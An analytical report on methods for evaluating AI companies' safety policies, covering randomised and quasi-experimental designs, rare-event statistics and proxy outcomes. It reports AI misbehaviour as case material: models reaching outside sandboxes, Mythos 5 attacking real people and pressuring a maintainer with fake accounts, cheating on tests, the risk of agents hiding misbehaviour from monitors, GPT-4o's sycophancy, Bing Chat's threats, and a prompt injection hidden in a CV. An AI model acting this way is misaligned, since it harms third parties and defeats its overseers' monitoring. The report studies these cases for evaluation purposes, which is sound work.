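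Finally, OpenAI argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt. It probably does, but people outside the company can learn only from what they see or what the company tells them. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Casper and colleagues say that Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the incident. Microsoft may have learned a lot from that release, but other developers could not learn much from it. OpenAI's account of its long-running model is more useful to them.

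Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the burden of proof in OpenAI's post, which he said subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). In the example, a company following that rule would release a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous, accepting an expected loss of 20 to avoid a loss of 15. Brundage also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. The post presents GPT-2 as a product of the company's earlier, more cautious approach, but its staged release looks a lot like iterative deployment.

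### Experiments on people who have not agreed

The people a release puts at risk may never have agreed to take part, even if it would teach the company a great deal. Van de Poel treats the introduction of any new technology as a social experiment, because some of its effects will appear only in use. He proposes 16 conditions for running such experiments responsibly, adapted from three codes of research ethics: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule. The table groups the conditions by principle and applies them to a chatbot that a company releases to the public on its own initiative.

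| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions | The chatbot release |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor the effects while protecting privacy; be able and willing to stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; avoid lock-in; preserve resilience | Feasible on servers, if the company tests first and expands slowly. Publishing the weights removes the ability to stop. |
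| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; divide responsibilities clearly | Benefits are likely. Responsibility becomes unclear when other firms build on the model. |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform the subjects; get approval from democratically legitimised bodies; give subjects influence; let them withdraw | Users know something about the risks and can leave. Other people usually have none of these protections. |
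| Justice | Protect or particularly benefit vulnerable people; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it | The company and its users get most of the benefits, while some of the harm falls on others. |

Suppose someone uses the chatbot to write personalised scam emails to pensioners. The scammer accepted the company's terms of use, but the pensioners agreed to nothing. Van de Poel explains why asking for their consent beforehand would not have worked. The company could not have identified everyone at risk, and any one of them could have vetoed a release that benefited millions. The information they needed to choose sensibly might also not have existed.

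Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimised body. Because a majority might sacrifice a minority, he adds rights to influence the experiment and to withdraw from it, as well as the conditions on justice. The pensioners have none of these protections. They cannot opt out of receiving scams, and the company cannot replace democratic approval with its own consultation, however careful.

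That failure doesn't automatically rule out the release. Van de Poel regards his conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. But without consent or public approval, the company has to justify the release mainly by keeping the harm small and being ready to stop. Van de Poel quotes a European expert group that worried in 2007 about enrolling citizens in "experiments which are not called by name". Even if a lab openly calls its release an experiment, it still enrolls people without asking them.

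In *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025) propose testing AI in schools in three stages. Researchers would first explore the likely effects, then try a prototype in a controlled setting, and only then run larger field experiments. The paper recommends this sequence when the teacher stays in control, and would require it when the teacher hands some oversight to the software. Research ethics committees would check the plans and could refer some decisions to a public committee. To follow this model fully, a company would need an outside body with similar authority.

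Trials of precautions usually raise fewer of these problems, but it matters whether the trial adds a precaution or removes one. A company might test a new safety filter by adding it for half its users, which would risk little more than annoying them. If all its users already have the filter, the company could make the same comparison by switching it off for half of them, but this would expose other people to extra danger.

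### Acting before the evidence is in

Insisting on evidence can also become an excuse for doing nothing, as Casper and colleagues argue about AI regulation. They put statements from a 1965 tobacco hearing and a 1990 paper against climate action next to a 2024 letter opposing a California AI bill, and challenge readers to tell them apart. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because companies disclose selectively, some harms are hard to measure, and unprecedented harms have left no record. Requiring strong evidence before acting would therefore lead policymakers to neglect the least visible risks.

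Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because measures such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers produce the missing evidence. Some critics call this too burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules usually cost much less than substantive ones, and that leading developers have already promised to take some of the most demanding measures the paper lists.

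Their objection is convincing against any rule that requires proof before a precaution. It is weaker against evaluating a precaution, because a company can start the precaution at once and study it while it runs. In the example with a 20% chance of danger, the company should restrict the model without waiting for more evidence, because restriction costs 15 and release has an expected cost of 20. If it then runs a perfect two-month trial at a cost of 3 while the restriction is in place, its total expected cost falls to 8.

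This approach still has drawbacks. Many of the precautions that labs adopt, including waiting periods, limit what they do with their models, so these precautions resemble substantive rules more than process rules. People may never recover the benefits they miss during a delay, even if the lab can lift the restriction in a day. A restriction can also prevent the lab from gathering the evidence needed to evaluate it, since nobody can observe how people would use a model they can't access. The lab may have to give a few closely monitored users access to learn whether to keep restricting everyone else. It may also lose interest in the evaluation once the precaution is in place, which is a good reason to set an expiry date at the start.

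## Finding out what would have happened otherwise

The effect of a safeguard on misuse is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the amount of misuse with the safeguard and Y(0) is the amount there would have been without it over the same period. A company that adopts the safeguard can observe only Y(1), so an evaluator has to estimate Y(0).

The simplest substitute for Y(0) is the amount of misuse before the safeguard. This works only if nothing else would have changed, which is rarely true of AI for long. Suppose a company adds a filter against requests for phishing emails in March, and by June it records 40% fewer of them. In those months it may also have released a model that scammers find less useful, or gained millions of new users who mostly want help with homework. Attackers may have learned to word their requests so that the company no longer recognises them, which would lower recorded misuse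 but not actual misuse. The company cannot tell how much of the 40% the filter caused. A rise would have been just as ambiguous, since misuse might have risen further without the filter.

### Assigning users, teams or tasks by lot

A randomised trial estimates Y(0) from people who go without the safeguard during the same weeks that others have it. Because chance decides who gets the safeguard, two large groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Any new model or scam also reaches both groups at the same time. The design suits a warning that appears when an AI agent, a model that acts on a user's behalf, is about to do something risky. The company can show the warning to a random half of its users and compare what the two halves do next. If a policy applies to the company's own staff, there may be too few teams to randomise but plenty of tasks. The company could then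 randomly choose which coding tasks need a second person's approval.

Adjusting statistically for differences between users can be a poor substitute for a lottery, even when a company has a lot of data. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested this approach on 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook. They set aside the randomised control groups and tried to estimate each advertisement's effect by comparing people who had seen it with similar people who had not, using more than 5,000 facts about each user. For early steps such as viewing a page, the median effect in the experiments was an increase of 29%. The better of their two statistical methods put it at 83% and the other at 173%. Facebook's software had selected who saw each advertisement partly by predicting who would respond, and the user data were not enough to correct for that. An AI company that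 warns only the users its software flags as suspicious would have the same problem. The warned users would probably misuse the model more than others, so the warning could look harmful even if it worked.

A randomised trial relies on the assumption that one person's assignment does not affect another person's outcome. Attackers can easily violate this assumption. If each half of a company's users would produce 100 incidents without a filter, and the filter makes 30 attackers switch to accounts in the unfiltered half, the company would count 70 incidents with the filter and 130 without. This would look like a 46% reduction, although the total is still 200. Spillover between the groups can also hide a real benefit, for example when users who see a warning pass the advice on to colleagues who don't see it.

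The usual remedy for spillover is a cluster randomised trial, which randomises whole groups whose members mostly deal with each other, such as all the accounts of one business customer. This reduces spillover, but a company has far fewer customers than users, so chance differences between the customers who get the policy and those who don't matter more.

### Rolling a safeguard out in random order

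Sometimes a company intends to give everyone the safeguard but cannot do it all at once. For instance, its security staff may be able to move only one research department a month onto better-protected computers. In a stepped-wedge trial, the company chooses the order at random. With four departments, the rollout could look like this.

| Department | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
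| First drawn | Old | New | New | New | New |
| Second drawn | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| Third drawn | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| Fourth drawn | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

The table shows the design's weakness, which is that observations of the new system come, on average, two months later than those of the old one. If security incidents were rising by 10 a month in every department anyway, a simple comparison of new with old would make the new system look worse by 20. Hemming and Taljaard (2020) point out in *Reflection on modern methods* that this design has such a confounder built in, whereas other randomised designs try to minimise them. The analyst has to model the trend over time, usually assuming it is the same in every group. Comparing departments within the same month is safer because it preserves the randomisation, as *Five questions to consider before conducting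 a stepped wedge trial* explains. In March, that means comparing the first two departments with the last two.

A department waiting its turn may also adopt some of the new rules early, and one that has just switched may keep its old habits for a while. Hemming and Taljaard suggest excluding data from a transition period after each switch from the analysis. They think an ordinary trial with two parallel groups is usually better where feasible, and the group that waited can still get the safeguard afterwards if it works. The stepped wedge makes most sense if the rollout has to be gradual and the realistic alternative is no randomisation.

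Drawing the order by lot takes little effort in that case, and it stops managers from putting the keenest departments first. In *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015) argue that random order rules out systematically biased allocation and makes the process more transparent. They discuss a planned trial in hospital wards whose investigators decided against randomising for ethical and logistical reasons.

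### Switching a safeguard on and off

If everybody on a service affects everybody else, a safeguard applied to one group will also affect the others. A company can instead flip a coin each day or hour to decide whether the safeguard is on for the whole service. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new way of setting fares. If only some drivers got the new fares, they would change their behaviour and so affect the earnings of the rest. The company therefore switches the entire city back and forth between the old and new fares.

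The key assumption is that carryover, the time one setting keeps affecting outcomes after a switch, is short. The effect of surge pricing typically fades within an hour or two, so the ride-hailing company can discard the data from a short period after each switch and use the rest. An AI company could use the design to test a rule that holds some of its agents' actions on a shared computing cluster until a person approves them, because the delays mostly end when the rule does. The design would be a poor way to test a warning that teaches users something, because they remember the lesson after the warning disappears. Attackers also complicate the design, because one who is blocked by a filter on Monday may try again on Tuesday when the filter is off.

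Switchbacks also give less information than their volume of data suggests. A service that handles a million conversations a day for four weeks has 28 million observations, but with one coin flip a day it has only 28 assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that the number of observations alone is a poor measure of a design's power. Shorter periods allow more flips, but carryover then contaminates a larger share of each period.

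### When everyone gets the policy on the same day

Companies often introduce a safeguard for all users at once. They can still do better than a before-and-after comparison if they have measured the outcome many times. An interrupted time series uses the earlier measurements to project what would have happened next, and compares the projection with what did happen. For weekly data, the model is often a line that can break when the policy starts:

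misuse in week t = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D + random variation

Here T is the week the policy starts, and D is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. The starting level is a and the existing trend is b. The policy's effect appears as an immediate jump, c, and a change in the trend, d.

*Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option* (Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues, 2015) calls interrupted time series analysis arguably the "next best" approach when nobody can randomise. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* recommends it for policies that reach a whole population over a clearly defined period, and reports that public health researchers have used it to study cycle helmet laws and changes to paracetamol packaging.

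The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the policy and that nothing else changed it at the same time. This assumption is hard for an AI company to meet, because each new model can also change the trend. The method suits a filter that the company switches on for every user midway between two model releases, after several months of stable records. If the company introduces the filter with a new model, as often happens with safeguards, no regression can separate their effects.

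### Comparing one company with its rivals

Evaluators can look at a company that did not adopt the policy to see what else was changing. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change at that company from the change at the company with the policy. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, company A starts checking the identity of new customers and company B does not.

| Serious incidents per million conversations (invented) | Before | After | Change |
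|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, with the check | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| Company B, without the check | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −15 |

Incidents at A fell from 50 to 45 per million with the check, so a before-and-after comparison suggests that the check prevented 5 per million. But incidents at B rose by 10 per million. If incidents at A would also have risen by 10 without the check, they would have reached 60, so the check prevented 15 per million.

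The key assumption is that, without the check, the two companies would have followed parallel trends. They need not start at the same level, since the subtraction removes any fixed gap between them. But if A improved its monitoring at the same time and began to notice more incidents, the gap would change, and the subtraction would not correct for that. The estimate also depends on whether "parallel" means the same absolute change or the same percentage change. B's incidents rose by 10 per million, which was an increase of a third. If A's would also have risen by a third, A would have reached about 67 per million, and the check prevented nearly 22. An evaluator can look at earlier periods to see which kind of trend the companies shared, but this cannot prove that they would have continued to share it.

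Rivals also react to each other. Suppose the check really prevents 15 incidents per million at any company that uses it, and only B's behaviour varies.

| What happens at company B (invented) | B's rate after | Estimated effect of A's check |
|---|---|---|
| B does nothing | 40 | −15 |
| B copies the check halfway through the period | 32.5 | −7.5 |
| B copies the check at the same time as A | 25 | 0 |
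| Some attackers whom A turns away move to B | 44 | −19 |

If B copies the check immediately, the evaluator finds no effect, although the policy is working at both companies. This is a particular problem for a company that wants to lead by example, because the more it persuades rivals to adopt the policy, the less an evaluator can learn from them about what would have happened without it. Displacement makes the policy look more effective than it is. In the last row the estimate is 19, but if the companies handle equal numbers of conversations, the check has prevented only 11 incidents for every million conversations at A, because 4 of the 15 moved to B.

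If no single rival is a good match, an evaluator can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of several companies whose combined incident rate closely tracked A's before the policy. Suppose B had 30 incidents per million and company C had 80. Weighting B at 60% and C at 40% gives 50, the same as A. If this average also matched A's ups and downs over many earlier months, it is a reasonable guide to what A's rate would have been without the policy.

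The method needs many companies to compare with A, but there are few leading AI companies. To judge whether a gap between A and its blend could be chance, evaluators often repeat the calculation for each of the other companies, as if it had adopted the policy. With five rivals, A's gap would be the largest of the six about one time in six even if the policy did nothing. All six companies would also have to count incidents in the same way and publish the rates. The evaluator could then combine the comparison with a long series of rates for each company, which is stronger than either method alone. Campbell's study of the Connecticut speeding crackdown did this with traffic deaths in neighbouring states.

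### METR's trial with software developers

Two randomised trials of AI in realistic work show that such trials are feasible, and also how they can go wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial of whether AI tools made programmers faster. It involved 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks that they already wanted to do, each lasting about two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. METR paid them $150 an hour and had them record their screens, so it could check that they followed the rules.

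Fixing the tasks before the coin flip was important. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, but AI can raise both counts without making anyone more productive, since it may write wordier code or lead people to split a job into smaller parts.

The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economics experts predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and can't be extended to later ones. Its lasting lesson is that timing the developers was necessary, because their own estimates were wrong even about the direction of the effect. Engineers' impressions of whether a safeguard slows them down, or makes their work safer, may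 be no more reliable.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the results were unreliable. Developers increasingly refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One of them wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours". METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

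In the raw estimates, AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits' time by 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were the ones where AI was likely to help most.

The coin flip still worked as designed in the second trial, but it could balance only the tasks that developers submitted, and they submitted fewer of the ones that mattered. A company that tests a strict safeguard on its own engineers should similarly expect them to keep their most urgent work out of the trial. To address this problem, METR is considering giving developers fixed tasks, running shorter and better-paid experiments, or assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. The last option would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruitment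 harder and reduce the study's statistical power.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The second trial addressed a fear behind many safety policies, that AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

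The researchers registered the trial before it began, and an independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups. The researchers blocked AI tools on the first group's devices. The participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged their work did not, because two couriers collected the samples and mixed them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Specialists had predicted 27%, and experienced forecasters 12%. With so few successes, the trial had little power to detect a difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even that gap fell just short of statistical significance. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that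 AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect of those models on novices, and weak evidence against a moderate one.

Two new models came out during the eight weeks, and the researchers gave them to the AI group. The internet group still showed what novices could do without AI in the same period, which a before-and-after study could not have done. But the AI being tested in August was slightly different from the AI tested in June. Researchers running any trial of a safeguard that lasts more than a few weeks will have to decide whether to freeze the model or let it change, and a frozen model may be out of date by the time the results are in.

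Both trials measured the effects of AI, not of a safety policy. METR varied whether developers could use AI, and Hong and colleagues' participants used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. With a fairly small change, the laboratory study could have tested a safeguard. The researchers could have given everyone the models and switched the classifiers on for half.

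### Trials that did vary a safeguard

A few recent studies have compared versions of a safeguard directly. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do simulated office tasks with an AI agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV led the agent to recommend the wrong job candidate. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three protections. The rate at which people noticed something wrong was 8.6% with a disclaimer at the start, 20% with a reminder beside every response, and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious.

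The order is plausible, but the exact figures are less certain because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people, while its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Every group also received some warning, so the study cannot show whether the disclaimer was better than nothing. People who saw the reminder or the alert and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system.

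A study in schools had the comparison that Li and colleagues lacked. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Some practised with a tutor that resembled ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version designed to protect their learning, and some without AI. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) describes the protected version as giving hints instead of answers. During practice, the ordinary tutor raised grades by 48% and the protected one by 127%. When the researchers took the tutors away, students who had used the ordinary one scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, a harm that the protected version mostly prevented.

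With three groups, the researchers could measure both the harm from AI and how much of it the safeguard prevented. With two, they could have measured only one of these. The experiment was much easier than a trial of safeguards against rare disasters, because a test can measure lost learning within weeks. Neither study was a company's test of its own safety policy, but a company that controls its own software could copy either design quite cheaply.

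### Which policies a company can randomise

A company can randomise a policy if it can apply the policy to some people or tasks and not others, and can repeat this many times. Much everyday safety work meets these conditions.

| Policy | What to assign by lot | What could spoil the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI agents | Tasks or teams | Engineers move risky work to wherever the monitoring is lighter. Closer monitoring also finds more incidents. |
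| Filters on requests | Whole customer organisations | Blocked users open new accounts or share ways round the filter. |
| Warnings | Individual users | Users remember old warnings or tell colleagues about them. |
| Access tiers | Places among applicants who only just qualify | Applicants who lose the lottery borrow someone else's access. |

For filters and monitoring, a company can avoid part of the measurement problem by running the same detection software on both groups and acting on its findings in only one, so that incidents are recorded the same way in both. Knowingly letting dangerous requests through is objectionable, so the company should keep blocking the worst ones for everybody and test only the additional filter. The trial then can't measure the effect of blocking the worst requests, but it can still show whether the additional filter is worth the annoyance it causes.

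A training pause is different because a company makes that decision once, for everything it does. When Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, nobody could observe what would have happened if it had gone ahead on schedule. Its rivals are a poor comparison group because there are only a handful of them, they differ in ways that matter, and they may respond to the pause by slowing down or trying to overtake.

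The company can still gather weaker evidence of a pause's effect. Before the pause starts, it can list the security work it expects to finish by the end and the work it would have finished without the pause. METR's first trial is a reason not to put much faith in forecasts like the second list, but a forecast that staff write beforehand is harder to distort than a recollection. The company can also hire the same outside team to attack its systems at the start and end of the pause, and compare how quickly it fixes security flaws during the pause with how quickly it fixed them in previous months. It can randomise choices within the pause, such as which teams try a new security tool first, although that tests the tool and not the pause.

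These methods are better at showing that a policy failed than at showing that it worked. If the company fixes no more weaknesses during the pause than in the same number of weeks before it, the pause probably did little for security. If it fixes three times as many, the pause may be the reason, but the increase could also come from an extra security team that the company had already planned to hire.

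## Measuring safety when serious harm is rare

An evaluator learns little from even a fair comparison if neither group has any incidents. The harms that AI companies fear most have never happened, so a policy that would prevent one can have the same results for years as a policy that does nothing. An evaluator can still work out how much evidence a record without incidents provides, and then look for more common events to count.

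### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a company puts an AI agent through n test scenarios, and in each one the agent has the same probability p of causing an incident. The chance that it gets through one scenario cleanly is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through all of them is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject, known as the 95% upper limit, solves this equation:

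(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, p is roughly 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and recommended using it when there are more than 30 patients.

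After 300 trials without an incident, the true incident rate could still be about 1%. An agent with that rate would cause about 10,000 incidents in a million tasks. To lower this upper limit to one in a million, the company would need about 3 million trials without an incident.

The shortcut is too rough when there are very few trials, so the exact equation is needed. A company that has released six models without a disaster, and counts each release as a trial, has an upper limit of 39% on the chance of disaster per release. Its releases may well be much safer than that, but the company's confidence that they are has to come from something other than its record.

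Some statisticians think the limit is the wrong number to use in a decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", which means combining the record with everything else known about the risk and considering the whole range of plausible rates. If an analyst initially thought every rate equally likely, the expected rate after 300 clean trials would be about 0.33%, a third of the 1% limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several limits makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose two components of a system have each passed 300 trials. Their limits add up to 2%, but on the same starting assumption, the chance that their combined rate is at least 2% is itself less than 2%, well below the 5% the analyst intended.

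Both objections are sound, but accepting them makes the answer depend on the starting assumption. A company that starts out expecting one disaster in 1,000 releases will expect almost the same rate after six releases without a disaster. Outsiders can judge the claim better if the company publishes the limit next to its own estimate.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't in tests of AI models. A company might run 20 scenarios 50 times each and report 1,000 trials. If runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, with a correlation of 0.2, those 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 93 independent ones. The upper limit is then roughly 3%, about ten times the 0.3% the company would get from dividing 3 by 1,000.

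### How many trials it takes to see a difference

An evaluator who does observe some incidents still has to tell a real difference from chance. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how Anthropic tested several of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to limit what an AI agent can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2.

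The number of trials each model needs depends on the two true rates, p₁ and p₂. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, a standard approximation is:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The term in square brackets is the chance variation in the two groups. The gap between the rates is squared, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

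| Rates to tell apart | Trials needed per group |
|---|---|
| 39% and 3.3% (Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5) | 17 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 47,000 |
| 3.3% and 3.1% (Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) | about 121,600 |

The approximation is poor for very small groups, so a cautious researcher would run about 25 trials instead of 17. An afternoon of testing could still show that Opus 5.5 behaves better than Mythos 5 in this sandbox, but almost no realistic test could show that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Opus 5.5. With 1,000 independent scenarios per model, Anthropic would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3.3% to about 1.4%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller fall.

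Detecting that a policy halves the rate of a rare harm takes roughly 47/p trials in each group, where p is the rate without the policy. If the harm happens once in a million tasks, that is 47 million tasks with the policy and 47 million without it. A company can reduce the number of trials it needs by making the test harsher so that the harm is more common, as Anthropic did when it weakened the sandbox. But it then has to argue that behaviour in a weak sandbox is evidence of behaviour in a strong one.

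### Near misses, detection times and broken safeguards

The alternative is to count a proxy outcome, a measurable stand-in for the harm. One candidate is the near miss, an event that could have done serious damage but didn't. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a hacking exercise. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) treated this as a serious incident even though it caused no real-world harm.

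Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This suggests a true rate between about 11% and 35%. If AISI had counted only disasters, it would have recorded none and could have concluded only that the rate of disasters was probably below 7%.

Near misses need a careful definition. Anthropic says the actions in those nine runs affected real people and organisations, so a stricter analyst might count some of them as harm. Severity is also a matter of judgement. When an outside tester saw another model, Mythos 5.1, exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox, Anthropic rated the incident as low severity but still reported it.

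Like recorded misuse, the number of recorded near misses depends on how hard people look. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found three break-ins, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. That review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth incident in August, which had happened in January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Counting these incidents by date of discovery would place all four in the summer, including the one from January. AISI describes its counts of models cheating on tests as lower bounds, because its monitor can miss cases.

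Time to detection is another common proxy, but the time until someone stops the agent is usually a better measure. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to an OpenAI case in which a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run didn't end until 2.5 hours after that, so the agent had plenty of time to do damage even though it was detected quickly.

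Average detection times leave out undetected incidents. Suppose a company catches nine incidents within an hour each, then searches its old records and finds a tenth that had gone unnoticed for seven months. Its average detection time rises from at most an hour to about three weeks, even though its monitoring has improved. Rein also warns that an agent able to tamper with the logs could defeat this kind of measurement, although current models still seem relatively bad at hiding what they have done.

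Companies can also pay testers to break their safeguards and record how long it takes. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. This roughly 40-fold increase is good evidence that casual attackers now have a harder time. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because AISI still found a way round every system it tested, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without having to find their own.

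### A proxy that improved while patients died

A proxy is a good guide when it lies on the causal path to the harm and the policy can affect the harm only through the proxy. Heart specialists learned why the second condition matters. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. It randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so judged by the proxy, the drugs had worked for every patient in the trial.

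Echt and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but they could also cause fatal heart rhythms. Doctors who looked only at the heart tracings would have kept prescribing the drugs.

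Safety training could fail in a similar way. If a company trains a model until testers no longer see it break rules, the model may have learned to follow the rules or to break them where testers don't look. Visible violations fall in both cases. To tell which happened, the company needs a measure that wasn't used in training, such as surprise inspections of the model's real work.

### When the measure becomes the target

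A safety measurement can become misleading simply because people use it to choose between models. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, each of which breaks out of a sandbox 3% of the time, and tests each version in 300 scenarios. Some versions will score better than others by chance. If the company publishes the best score, it will average about 1.6%, roughly half the true rate, even if every test was run honestly. The company can correct the error by testing its chosen version again on new scenarios.

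The error is harder to correct when the company trains the model on the measure. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour nobody wanted, and retesting with the same measure will repeat the mistake. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had in spring 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

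OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that during training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that people's feedback tended to favour agreeable answers.

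Before the launch, OpenAI put the update through several kinds of test:

| Test | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of ability, usefulness and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
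| A launch evaluation for sycophancy | OpenAI did not have one |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of that work had become part of the launch process, and nobody had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a vague unease, and it later said that relying on the results was "the wrong call".

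By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, which reduced the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

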